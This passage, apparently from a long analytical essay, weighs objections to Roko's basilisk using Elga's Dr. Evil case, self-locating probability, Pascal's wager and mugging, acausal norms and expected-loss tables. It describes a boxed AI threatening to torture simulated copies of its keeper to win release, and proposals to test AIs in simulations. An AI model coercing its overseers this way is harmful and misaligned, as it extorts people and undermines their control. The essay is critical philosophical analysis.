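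Even if Alice sees the copy as a stranger, she has reason to care about it, because torture is terrible for anyone. The AI could therefore in principle use the copy as a hostage. But Alice would also have to count the other strangers it might torture. Suppose the basilisk has a 1 per cent chance of existing and would spare her copy if she helped. Her help would then prevent 0.01 cases of torture on average. If her help also made the basilisk more likely by 1 in 100 million, and the basilisk would torture copies of 10 million other people, her help would add 0.1 cases on average, so her concern for strangers would give her a reason to refuse.

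RationalWiki makes a better point about the AI's incentive. The defender suggested that an AI might punish everyone like Alice, which assumed that the AI couldn't tell which of them would give in. But a copy accurate enough to be Alice would probably show the AI that the threat didn't move her.

These objections don't apply to people who are still alive when the AI arrives, since it can punish them without copying anyone. They also don't settle whether you might already be a copy, because such a copy need not match anyone who has died.

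## Whether you might already be the copy

The objections about timing and identity both assume that you are living before the AI exists. Neither applies if you are a copy that the AI is already running, because it could punish you after you refused, and you would be the one who felt it. Whether you should worry depends on how likely you are to be a copy and what you would gain by obeying if you were one.

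### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil, a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of his base, where it is having exactly the same experiences as he is, including reading this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders within ten minutes and torture it otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies or misleads.

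Dr. Evil might not care what happens to a duplicate, but the duplicate is thinking the same thing, and neither of them can tell which one he is. Elga proposes that if you know your world contains several people whose experiences you can't tell apart from your own, you should think it equally likely that you are any of them. Dr. Evil should therefore put the chance that he is the duplicate at one half, and surrender.

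Elga's argument for the rule uses a man called Al and a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss the coin. If it lands heads, only Al wakes up, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate does. Al knew the plan beforehand. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about how the coin landed, so he should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent.

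Now let both of them wake up, and let *a* be the probability that each gives to being Al. Suppose that one of them then learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. He now knows just what the lone waker knew. His probability for heads becomes

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

If he was 90 per cent sure of being Al, this comes to 50 per cent, which is far too high for that coin. It comes to 10 per cent only if *a* is one half.

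Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that this treats ignorance as if it were a known risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Nobody has such a reason for assigning a particular probability to a nuclear attack this century, and Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's question is more like the nuclear case. Dr. Evil should treat the two possibilities alike, but he could do so by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

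Weatherson therefore denies that the man who wakes up must still put heads at 10 per cent. He compares the man to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won the race. She used to have a clear probability for the die roll, but now the roll is as uncertain to her as the race. Similarly, the man who wakes up learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al, and he has no clear probability for being Al.

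Elga's rule also gives strange results when there could be infinitely many duplicates. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and rolls again for both. He keeps doubling the number until he rolls a 6. Everyone in the room faces a single roll, so the chance of torture seems to be 1 in 6. Yet whenever the game ends, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of all the Odysseuses who have existed, such as 2 out of 3 or 4 out of 7, so the chance under Elga's rule is more than one half.

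A limit on the number of duplicates would remove that paradox, and Weatherson's main objection doesn't make Dr. Evil safe. If the chance that he is the duplicate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, he still has good reason to be afraid. But he can no longer calculate an exact risk by counting duplicates, as people usually do for the basilisk.

### An AI in a box

In a LessWrong post of February 2010, Armstrong described an early version of a boxed AI's threat to torture copies of its keeper. The AI tells the keeper, Dave, that it will start several million copies of him in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and asks how sure he is that he is outside the box.

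*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* attributes this kind of argument to Roko too, but the passages from his post quoted in LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* don't suggest that the reader might already be a simulation. Later writers seem to have combined Armstrong's idea with Roko's.

If there are *N* copies and one original, and you can't tell which you are, then by Elga's rule your chance of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1). With a million copies, that is 99.9999 per cent. But this chance is conditional on somebody running the copies. Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists because a perfectly honest source told him. Dave has only the AI's claim that his copies exist, and a reader of the basilisk argument has received no message.

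Elga's rule covers only people who exist in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to extend the rule to different possible worlds, because you would then have to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person, merely because the two would feel the same. You may reasonably think such a deception very unlikely, even if you can't rule it out.

Schwarz rejected even the restricted rule in 2004. If enough deluded duplicates of him will exist somewhere in the future, the rule requires him to be very unsure whether he has hands, and he thinks he should be sure that he does. Someone who agrees with him can dismiss the threat at once. Still, it is more useful to grant Elga's rule and see how much it helps the defender.

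Let *p* be the probability that a basilisk will exist and run *N* copies of you. The simplest approach is to estimate *p* from ordinary evidence, then use Elga's rule to divide it equally among the people you might be. Your chance of being a copy is then *pN*/(*N* + 1), which is always less than *p*. Some researchers instead use the self-indication assumption, which treats a world as more probable the more people it contains in your position. Your chance is then *pN*/(*pN* + 1). The table takes *p* to be one in a million.

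| Number of copies | If the AI certainly runs them | Settling *p* by ordinary evidence | Favouring worlds with more people like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999999% | 1 in a million | 99.9% |

Under the second rule, a defender can make you almost certain that you are a copy just by imagining an AI that makes more copies. The rule is hard to accept in this case because nobody has looked at any new evidence about AI. But every rule for these problems has some odd results, so philosophers have not settled the matter in favour of the middle column.

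### One in ten thousand against one

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to show that merely thinking about the basilisk is evidence that you are in a simulation. It compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, with about 7 billion people, of whom perhaps one in ten thousand has ever thought about the basilisk. In the second, people who gave in to the fear have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all thinking about it.

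The poster then uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your world. The probability that a randomly picked observer is thinking about the basilisk is 0.0001 on the first hypothesis and close to 1 on the second. Finding yourself thinking about it therefore multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by about 10,000.

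That is a large factor, but you have to apply it to the odds you started with:

| Probability of the simulated universe before the calculation | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The second hypothesis should start with a low probability, because it requires that somebody built an AI able to fill the universe with minds and wanted to use it for this. These people supposedly feared that they were simulations themselves, but that fear was reasonable only if the hypothesis was already likely.

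The factor of 10,000 also depends on whom you compare yourself with. If you count only people who are thinking about the basilisk, you were certain to be thinking about it under either hypothesis, so the factor is 1. The poster came to suspect another flaw, which is that each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is the poster, so filling the universe with other people shouldn't make the poster likelier to be in a simulation. It is an open question which of these approaches is right, and the answer determines whether the evidence is overwhelming or absent.

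The calculation would also support absurd theories. Suppose one person in ten thousand is buttering toast at this moment. Any of them could use the same step to multiply the odds that the universe is full of simulated people buttering toast. The poster admits that the calculation would support any theory on which most observers share your thoughts, and that it might lead to solipsism, the view that only your own mind exists. The poster responds that the basilisk at least explains why somebody would make so many observers with the same thought. That is a reason to start with better odds for the basilisk than for the toast, but only if threatening people this way would work.

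### What a copy could achieve by obeying

Suppose Alice is a copy and gives her savings to an AI company. The company and the money are part of the simulation, and the AI running the simulation already exists. Her donation achieves nothing, so the AI must have some other use for her.

The AI might want to predict what people like her would do. A simulation made for that purpose can stop as soon as she has decided, because the AI would learn nothing more about her choice by punishing her. A thousand years of torture would take about 53 million times as long to run as ten minutes of deliberation, so the AI could use the same computing power to simulate another 53 million people deciding. It may not need the prediction, because by 2090 it can look up what people did in 2026.

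The defender needs a simulation that carries on into the punishment, and the only reason so far for running one is its effect on the originals. They are supposed to help because they can't tell whether they are copies. This makes the basilisk different from the two cases it resembles:

| | Dr. Evil | Dave and the boxed AI | The basilisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the target hears of the copies | From a source that never lies | From the AI | From an argument that people wrote |
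| What the original is doing while the copies run | Still deciding | Still deciding | Nothing, having decided long before |
| What the threatener can still get | Surrender | Release | Nothing |

The copy version solves the timing problem for the person who refuses, but not for the AI. The AI still has no reason to torture a copy unless the originals could tell a real punisher from a bluffer. In the other two cases, too, the threatener gains nothing by torturing a copy once the original has refused. Elga avoids this problem by stipulating that the Force's messages are true.

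Alice also can't decide to obey only if she is a copy. The copies and the original reason the same way from the same evidence, so if the copies obey out of fear, the original does too, and really helps build the basilisk.

How much this matters to Alice depends on what she cares about. Armstrong later made a similar point in a technical report about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes up once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. He argues that the right decision depends on how much Beauty cares about her other copies and whether they share her goals. Suppose that obeying would do Alice 10 units of harm and punishment 1,000, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI that runs a million copies of her. If she cares only about herself and judges that chance by ordinary evidence, refusing does her 0.001 units of harm on average, so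 she refuses. If she cares equally about every copy, refusing does 1,000 units of harm on average and obeying only about 20, including the harm to her copies. She then seems to have a strong reason to obey.

But both sums use a fixed probability that the AI runs the copies. An AI that reasons like Bob would run them only if it expected people like Alice to give in. If Alice cares about her copies, the best thing she can do for them may be to become someone who wouldn't give in, so that nobody has a reason to make them.

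She would also have to know what the AI wants. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil's enemies can duplicate memories but can't invent them, so Dr. Evil can still trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, even if he isn't sure that he is Dr. Evil. An AI that makes up new people can make up their memories too. If Alice is one of its inventions, then Roko's post, the company she gave money to and everything she has read about superintelligence could also be invented. She believed in the basilisk because of what she knew about the world, and she can no longer rely on any of it, so she can't rule out that whoever is running her might be punishing people who obey.

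### Turning the doubt on the AI

Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with his own conclusion, because he disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all having his experiences, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. When he got the message, he would have thought it likely that he was one of those brains, and he would have refused to surrender. The Force could have answered with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

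People could also try to use the same doubt against an AI. According to a commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, Rolf Nelson suggested that we promise to build thousands of simulations in which an AI seems to have taken over, and to punish the AI if it mistreats anyone there. A real AI that had taken over would then have to wonder whether it was in one of them. The original poster thought this might deter an AI, but disliked the idea of making minds in order to punish them.

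The blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) notes that a plan of this kind resembles the story of Dr. Evil. Its writer guesses that Elga wouldn't really surrender in that situation. An AI might also refuse.

Still, even a small doubt could be enough to stop the AI from punishing. With the earlier invented numbers, an updateless AI gained 4.1 units more from a policy of punishing refusers than from never punishing. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that somebody is testing it, and that it would lose a million units by failing the test. Its average loss would be 10 units, more than it gains from the policy. An AI that reasons causally would lose nothing by sparing refusers, even without this doubt.

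A superintelligence might be better than Alice at telling whether it is in a simulation. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes using simulated tests to give strong agents a reason to protect weak ones. One commenter doubts that people will ever understand a superintelligence well enough to fool every part of its mind. The commenter also thinks that a powerful civilisation that already knew how to make AI safe would have no reason to run the tests.

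The AI would still have to guess what its watchers wanted. But developers who don't yet know whether their AI is safe have an obvious reason to put it in a simulated world and see how it treats the people there, and they would hope it left those people alone.

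## Whether obeying would lower anyone's risk

Even if some future AI might punish Alice for refusing to help it, obeying makes her safer only if it doesn't expose her to an equally bad risk from somewhere else. Critics doubt that obeying would make her safer, for much the same reason that people doubt Pascal's wager.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Pascal's wager is an argument for becoming a Christian, made by the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four possible outcomes. If God exists, Christians get endless bliss and everyone else gets endless punishment. If he doesn't, Christians have lost some Sunday mornings, which everyone else spent as they liked. Because eternity matters so much more than a few Sundays, the argument goes, you should believe even if you think God is unlikely to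 exist.

Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* considers what the basilisk owes to older religious arguments, and it clearly resembles Pascal's wager. But the punishment in Roko's version is enormous but apparently finite, as RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out. Roko's version therefore does not face one standard objection to Pascal, which Philosophy Now's *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager* gives as the difficulty of saying what an infinite gain means.

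The other standard objection, which is harder to escape, is that there are many possible gods, and any of them might punish people for believing in the wrong one. A god might even punish those who believe only as a bet. Likewise, for each AI that punishes people who didn't help, we can describe another that punishes people who did. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer called AM hates humanity for having created it, kills nearly everyone and torments the last five survivors.

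The opposing AI could be less strange than AM. In *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, Horosphere discusses an objection from the LessWrong user Interstice, who thinks that many possible AIs could be competing for influence over the people who might create them. If Alice helps one, she makes its rivals less likely to exist, so they have the same motive to threaten her for helping as the first had to threaten her for refusing.

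The two best-known versions of the basilisk make conflicting demands. Roko's AI wants people to give their money to reducing existential risk. Horosphere suggests that someone obeying the refined basilisk might speed up AI progress, resign from a job making AI safe, or try to stop others from warning people about the danger. A person who gave her savings to AI safety would obey the first AI but hinder the second.

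### The expected loss from obeying and from refusing

Let *r* be the probability that some AI will punish Alice if she refuses but not if she obeys, and let *o* be the probability that some AI will punish her if she obeys but not if she refuses. An AI that would hurt her either way makes no difference to her choice. Suppose that obeying costs her 1 unit and that either punishment would cost her 1 million. Her expected losses are:

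- refuse: 1,000,000 × *r*
- obey: 1 + 1,000,000 × *o*

Obeying is better only if *r* is greater than *o* by more than one in a million.

| *r* | *o* | Loss from refusing | Loss from obeying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | Obey |
| 0.1% | 0.099% | 1,000 | 991 | Obey |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,001 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 0.101% | 1,000 | 1,011 | Refuse |

The basilisk argument usually covers only the first row, where nothing can go wrong for people who obey. In each of the other three rows, *o* changes by only one in 100,000, which is enough to reverse the decision. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of an AI that doesn't exist yet anywhere near that precisely.

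A worse punishment doesn't help the defender, because it applies to both lines. If each punishment did Alice a trillion units of harm, a difference of more than one in a trillion between *r* and *o* would decide whether she should obey. She would therefore have to compare the two more precisely as the punishment got worse.

If Alice has no idea whether *r* or *o* is larger, the threats give her no reason to obey, and she would still certainly lose something by obeying. Her ignorance doesn't mean that the two probabilities are equal, just as not knowing which of two suitcases is heavier doesn't mean that they weigh the same. But a defender of the argument needs some evidence that *r* is larger.

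### Whether the familiar basilisk is likelier than its opposite

Horosphere thinks there is such evidence, because almost any AI would want to exist and the familiar basilisk is the threat most people have heard of.

A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals (proper one)*, rightly notes that people won't pick an AI at random from all possible minds, so an objection about opposing AIs has to concern AIs that might really arise. Describing an AI that punishes its helpers doesn't make it as likely as one that punishes people who refused to help.

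What frightens people has very little effect on which AI gets built, though. One LessWrong user told Horosphere that how obvious a threat is to people who know almost nothing about future AIs is a tiny factor in which AI comes to exist. Horosphere agreed, but replied that it might still affect what an AI chooses to do once it exists. Perhaps it could, but knowing which threat people had in mind wouldn't give the AI a reason to carry it out.

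The wish to exist is better evidence, but it helps the defender less than it seems to, because each AI would want itself to exist, not AI in general. If twenty people apply for one job, helping one of them hurts the other nineteen. Horosphere suggests that the AIs without human values could act as a group, since all of them would accept some human pain in exchange for existing in more possible worlds. But they agree only on their willingness to hurt people. They would still have to agree on what they want people to do, and Alice would have to guess those terms without having met any of them.

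Using the AI's motives to show that *r* is larger also raises a problem. An AI that punishes people *in order to get help* would punish refusal, but it would have this reason to punish only if punishment brought in help, which critics of the third and fourth premises deny. If they are right, most of the remaining danger comes from AIs that punish out of malice, from some peculiar idea of justice, or by mistake. We have much less reason to expect such an AI to spare the people who helped it.

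Obeying might even attract threats. A LessWrong user compared it to danegeld, the money that English kings paid Viking raiders, which gave them a reason to come back for more. An AI that profits from threats has more reason to threaten people who give in than people who refuse. Nobody knows how much this raises *o*, but the argument is at least as strong as the one from the fame of Roko's post.

Being unable to rank threats like the basilisk's is a reason not to organise your life around any of them. In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a commenter concludes that there is no way to know which god to bet on and that you will lose whatever you do. This is too gloomy, because being unable to rank the threats doesn't suggest that any of them will come true.

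### Pascal's mugging

A defender might argue that even a very small difference between *r* and *o* is enough if the punishment is bad enough. This raises a puzzle that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer, pointing out that for any probability above zero, some reward is large enough to make the deal worthwhile. He eventually promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

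Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should have done this, but it is surprisingly difficult to say where he went wrong. There are several proposals:

- Put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be more than a billion times as bad as the cost of obeying, a chance below one in a billion could never justify obeying. The limit may seem arbitrary, however, and two disasters near it will count as almost equally bad even if one involves far more suffering.
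- Ignore probabilities below some threshold. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million could run 20,000 red lights, each with a one-in-two-million chance of a crash, and build up a total risk of about 1 per cent.
- Make the probability fall as the claim gets bigger. The economist Robin Hanson suggested doubting claims that you are in an unusual position to affect a vast number of people. This works better against a mugger who threatens billions of strangers than against a basilisk that threatens only you.

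Whether Alice needs any of these depends on the probability she starts with. Horosphere rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging and uses a probability of 0.1 per cent for the basilisk. People sensibly take precautions against risks of that size. If Alice thought the chance was one in a thousand, calling the argument a Pascal's mugging wouldn't answer her. She would need a reason to think that the chance was lower, or that obeying was just as dangerous.

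But if she thinks the chance is one in ten billion, and the punishment is 1 million units, refusing loses her 0.0001 units on average, while obeying loses her 1. To make obeying worthwhile, someone would have to do what the mugger does and persuade her that the punishment was over ten thousand times worse than she had supposed.

At one point Horosphere goes further and argues that for a person undergoing sufficiently painful torture, nothing matters more than avoiding it. A commenter on the post replied that extreme suffering outweighs everything else only if it is also likely enough. This is a good reply because almost anything you do has some minute chance of ending in torture, including helping to build a superintelligence. If avoiding torture came before everything else at any probability, Alice would again have to compare *r* with *o*, and obey or refuse based on differences far too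 small for her to detect.

### Acausal normalcy

Other minds might also restrain a basilisk. In *acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that it is a mistake to fixate on deals with one particular partner who might treat us badly, such as the basilisk. If many civilisations are reasoning about each other without contact, it is more useful for each to ask what nearly all of them would agree to than to look for one partner to bargain with. Critch expects the answers to look a lot like ordinary morality, and thinks moral philosophers have been doing a rough version of this reasoning for centuries.

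Critch considers respect for boundaries the most promising norm. A boundary might be a cell membrane, a person's skin, a computer firewall or a national border, and respecting it means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing. Beings that can think about norms probably have some boundary they want others to respect, so each can expect the others to conclude that boundaries should be respected. Rebuilding somebody to torture them would be an appalling violation of this norm. Civilisations could also support a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes.

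Writing about commitment races, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about "utility function inverters", agents that pressure others by threatening to bring about the opposite of what their targets want. He thinks sane agents should oppose all of them, because nobody wants to live in a reality where this is a normal way to negotiate. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* counts the basilisk as one of these agents.

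Horosphere puts numbers on this possibility. Suppose an AI expects to lose a millionth of the space it could otherwise control, because a friendlier superintelligence might attack it for torturing humans. To be worthwhile, its policy of punishing people would have to make it at least a millionth likelier to exist. If each frightened helper made it a hundred-millionth likelier to exist, it would need 100 helpers who wouldn't have helped an AI that was only bluffing. Horosphere finds it plausible that the gain could be large enough, and adds that unfriendly AIs might greatly outnumber friendly ones or be too far away for them to reach.

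Critch's norms might not protect humans. A reviewer of the essay on LessWrong thinks that we may not be "advanced" enough to count, or that our treatment of animals may already have marked us as a species that others can mistreat. The reviewer also notes that Critch offers little mathematics to show that boundaries would matter so much, and that the real norms might depend on facts we know nothing about, such as most civilisations hating logarithmic spirals. Horosphere also fears that humans would be left out. An AI that excluded weaker minds would have to worry that a stronger one might exclude it, but it might be confident enough not to care.

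A single dominant AI might have no need to get along with anyone. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider how an AI's surroundings could affect its goals. An AI with powerful neighbours may change its own goals to make its promises believable or to resist blackmail. An AI facing fierce competition from many equals may have to give up nearly everything it originally wanted in order to survive. But an AI that is by far the most powerful agent doesn't have to worry about how others treat it, and can keep its original goals.

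This objection is strong when applied to ordinary neighbours but weaker against Critch, who is discussing civilisations that never meet. A dominant AI that reasons causally can ignore such civilisations, but it also has no reason to punish people for what they did before it existed. An AI that punishes people for acausal reasons also has to consider what distant minds would agree to, even if it is the strongest mind in its own region. It may still conclude that those minds wouldn't care about humans.

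Critch strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey these norms. A norm against extortion would count against an AI that punishes helpers as well as one that punishes refusers. It would therefore lower both *o* and *r*, but it wouldn't help Alice work out which is larger.

### Whether the threat defeats itself

People who believe in the basilisk could try to stop anyone from building it instead of helping it. Roko accepted this when he sided with the mob with pitchforks. Threats normally work better when more people believe them, but if too many people believed this one, it could fail because they would prevent the basilisk from being built.

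Horosphere's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma doesn't quite fit, because Alice's best choice here depends on what other people do. Suppose that helping costs her 10 units, that the punishment would cost her 1,000, and that she can't build the AI alone:

| | Everyone else helps | Nobody else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | −10 | −10 |
| Alice refuses | −1,000 | 0 |

Alice does better by helping if everyone else helps, and by refusing if nobody else does. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If everyone refused, they would all be safe without giving anything up, and nobody would have a selfish reason to start helping. The threat gives Alice a reason to help only if she expects others to build the AI.

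With these numbers, and if no other AI would punish her for helping, Alice should help once she thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that others will build an AI that punishes refusers. That threshold is low, so the game doesn't rule out a panic. Opposing the AI may also do little for Alice, since one more opponent hardly changes the outcome. But building a basilisk deliberately would require a large number of people to agree on a design that threatens all of them. Agreeing not to build one looks easier, and people who had never heard of the threat would have good reason to join that agreement.

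Horosphere answered that nobody has to build a basilisk on purpose. But if developers build the AI for other reasons, they don't need help from people like Alice, so the AI gains little from such people's fear. If it couldn't exist without frightened helpers, those helpers could prevent it by refusing. A defender can say that the AI would value even a slightly better chance of existing, or an earlier start. But it would then be interested mainly in people who could affect whether or when it arrives, and most people who read about the basilisk have no obvious way to do that.

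Helping could also endanger everyone else. According to the commenter who answered Horosphere about extreme suffering, the most common view is that an AI is more likely to kill you than to torture you. An AI that wanted only paperclips could spare its helpers from torture and still kill them along with everyone else. Suppose Alice's help raised the chance of such an AI by one in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, she would cause 80 deaths on average to protect herself from a punishment that might never come.

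### How likely the premises are together

The sixth premise, that obeying lowers your risk, helps a defender only if the other five also hold. How unlikely this makes the whole argument depends partly on how you divide it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* counts at least four premises, and RationalWiki lists twelve conditions. Giving each one even odds and multiplying yields 1 in 16 for four premises, 1 in 64 for six and 1 in 4,096 for twelve. The argument is equally likely however you divide it, so these figures can't measure its real probability.

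Small differences of opinion about each step also compound. In a comment that RationalWiki reproduces, Roko put the chance of coming to harm through such ideas at "1/500 type numbers". To get that figure from six premises, you would have to give each one about a 35 per cent chance on average, assuming the earlier ones were true. At about 2 per cent each, you would get one in ten billion. Two people who both doubt every premise could therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of 20 million.

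The probabilities of the premises can be multiplied together only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. If two premises each have a 10 per cent chance of being true and are independent, the chance that both are true is 1 per cent. But if the second is 80 per cent likely when the first is true, the chance is 8 per cent. The third and fourth premises may be related in this way, since an AI whose policy can matter to earlier choices is more likely to gain from punishing people. If so, treating them as independent would make the argument look weaker than it is.

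Other premises make each other less likely. An AI that can rebuild Alice accurately can probably also see that threatening her doesn't work, so evidence for the second premise can count against the fourth. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, but the fourth had only a 10 per cent chance when the second was true, the chance of both would be 5 per cent. Multiplying the two 50 per cent figures would wrongly give 25 per cent.

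Some of RationalWiki's conditions aren't necessary. A person who is still alive when the AI arrives doesn't have to believe anything about copies, and no version of the argument requires timeless decision theory to be so obviously true that every friendly superintelligence would adopt it. The argument could also succeed in more than one way, since the AI might punish survivors, make copies later or already be running copies. The chance that at least one of these versions is right is higher than the chance of any single one. Even a careful calculation of that chance would give Alice only an estimate of *r*, and she would still need to know whether *r* was larger than *o*.
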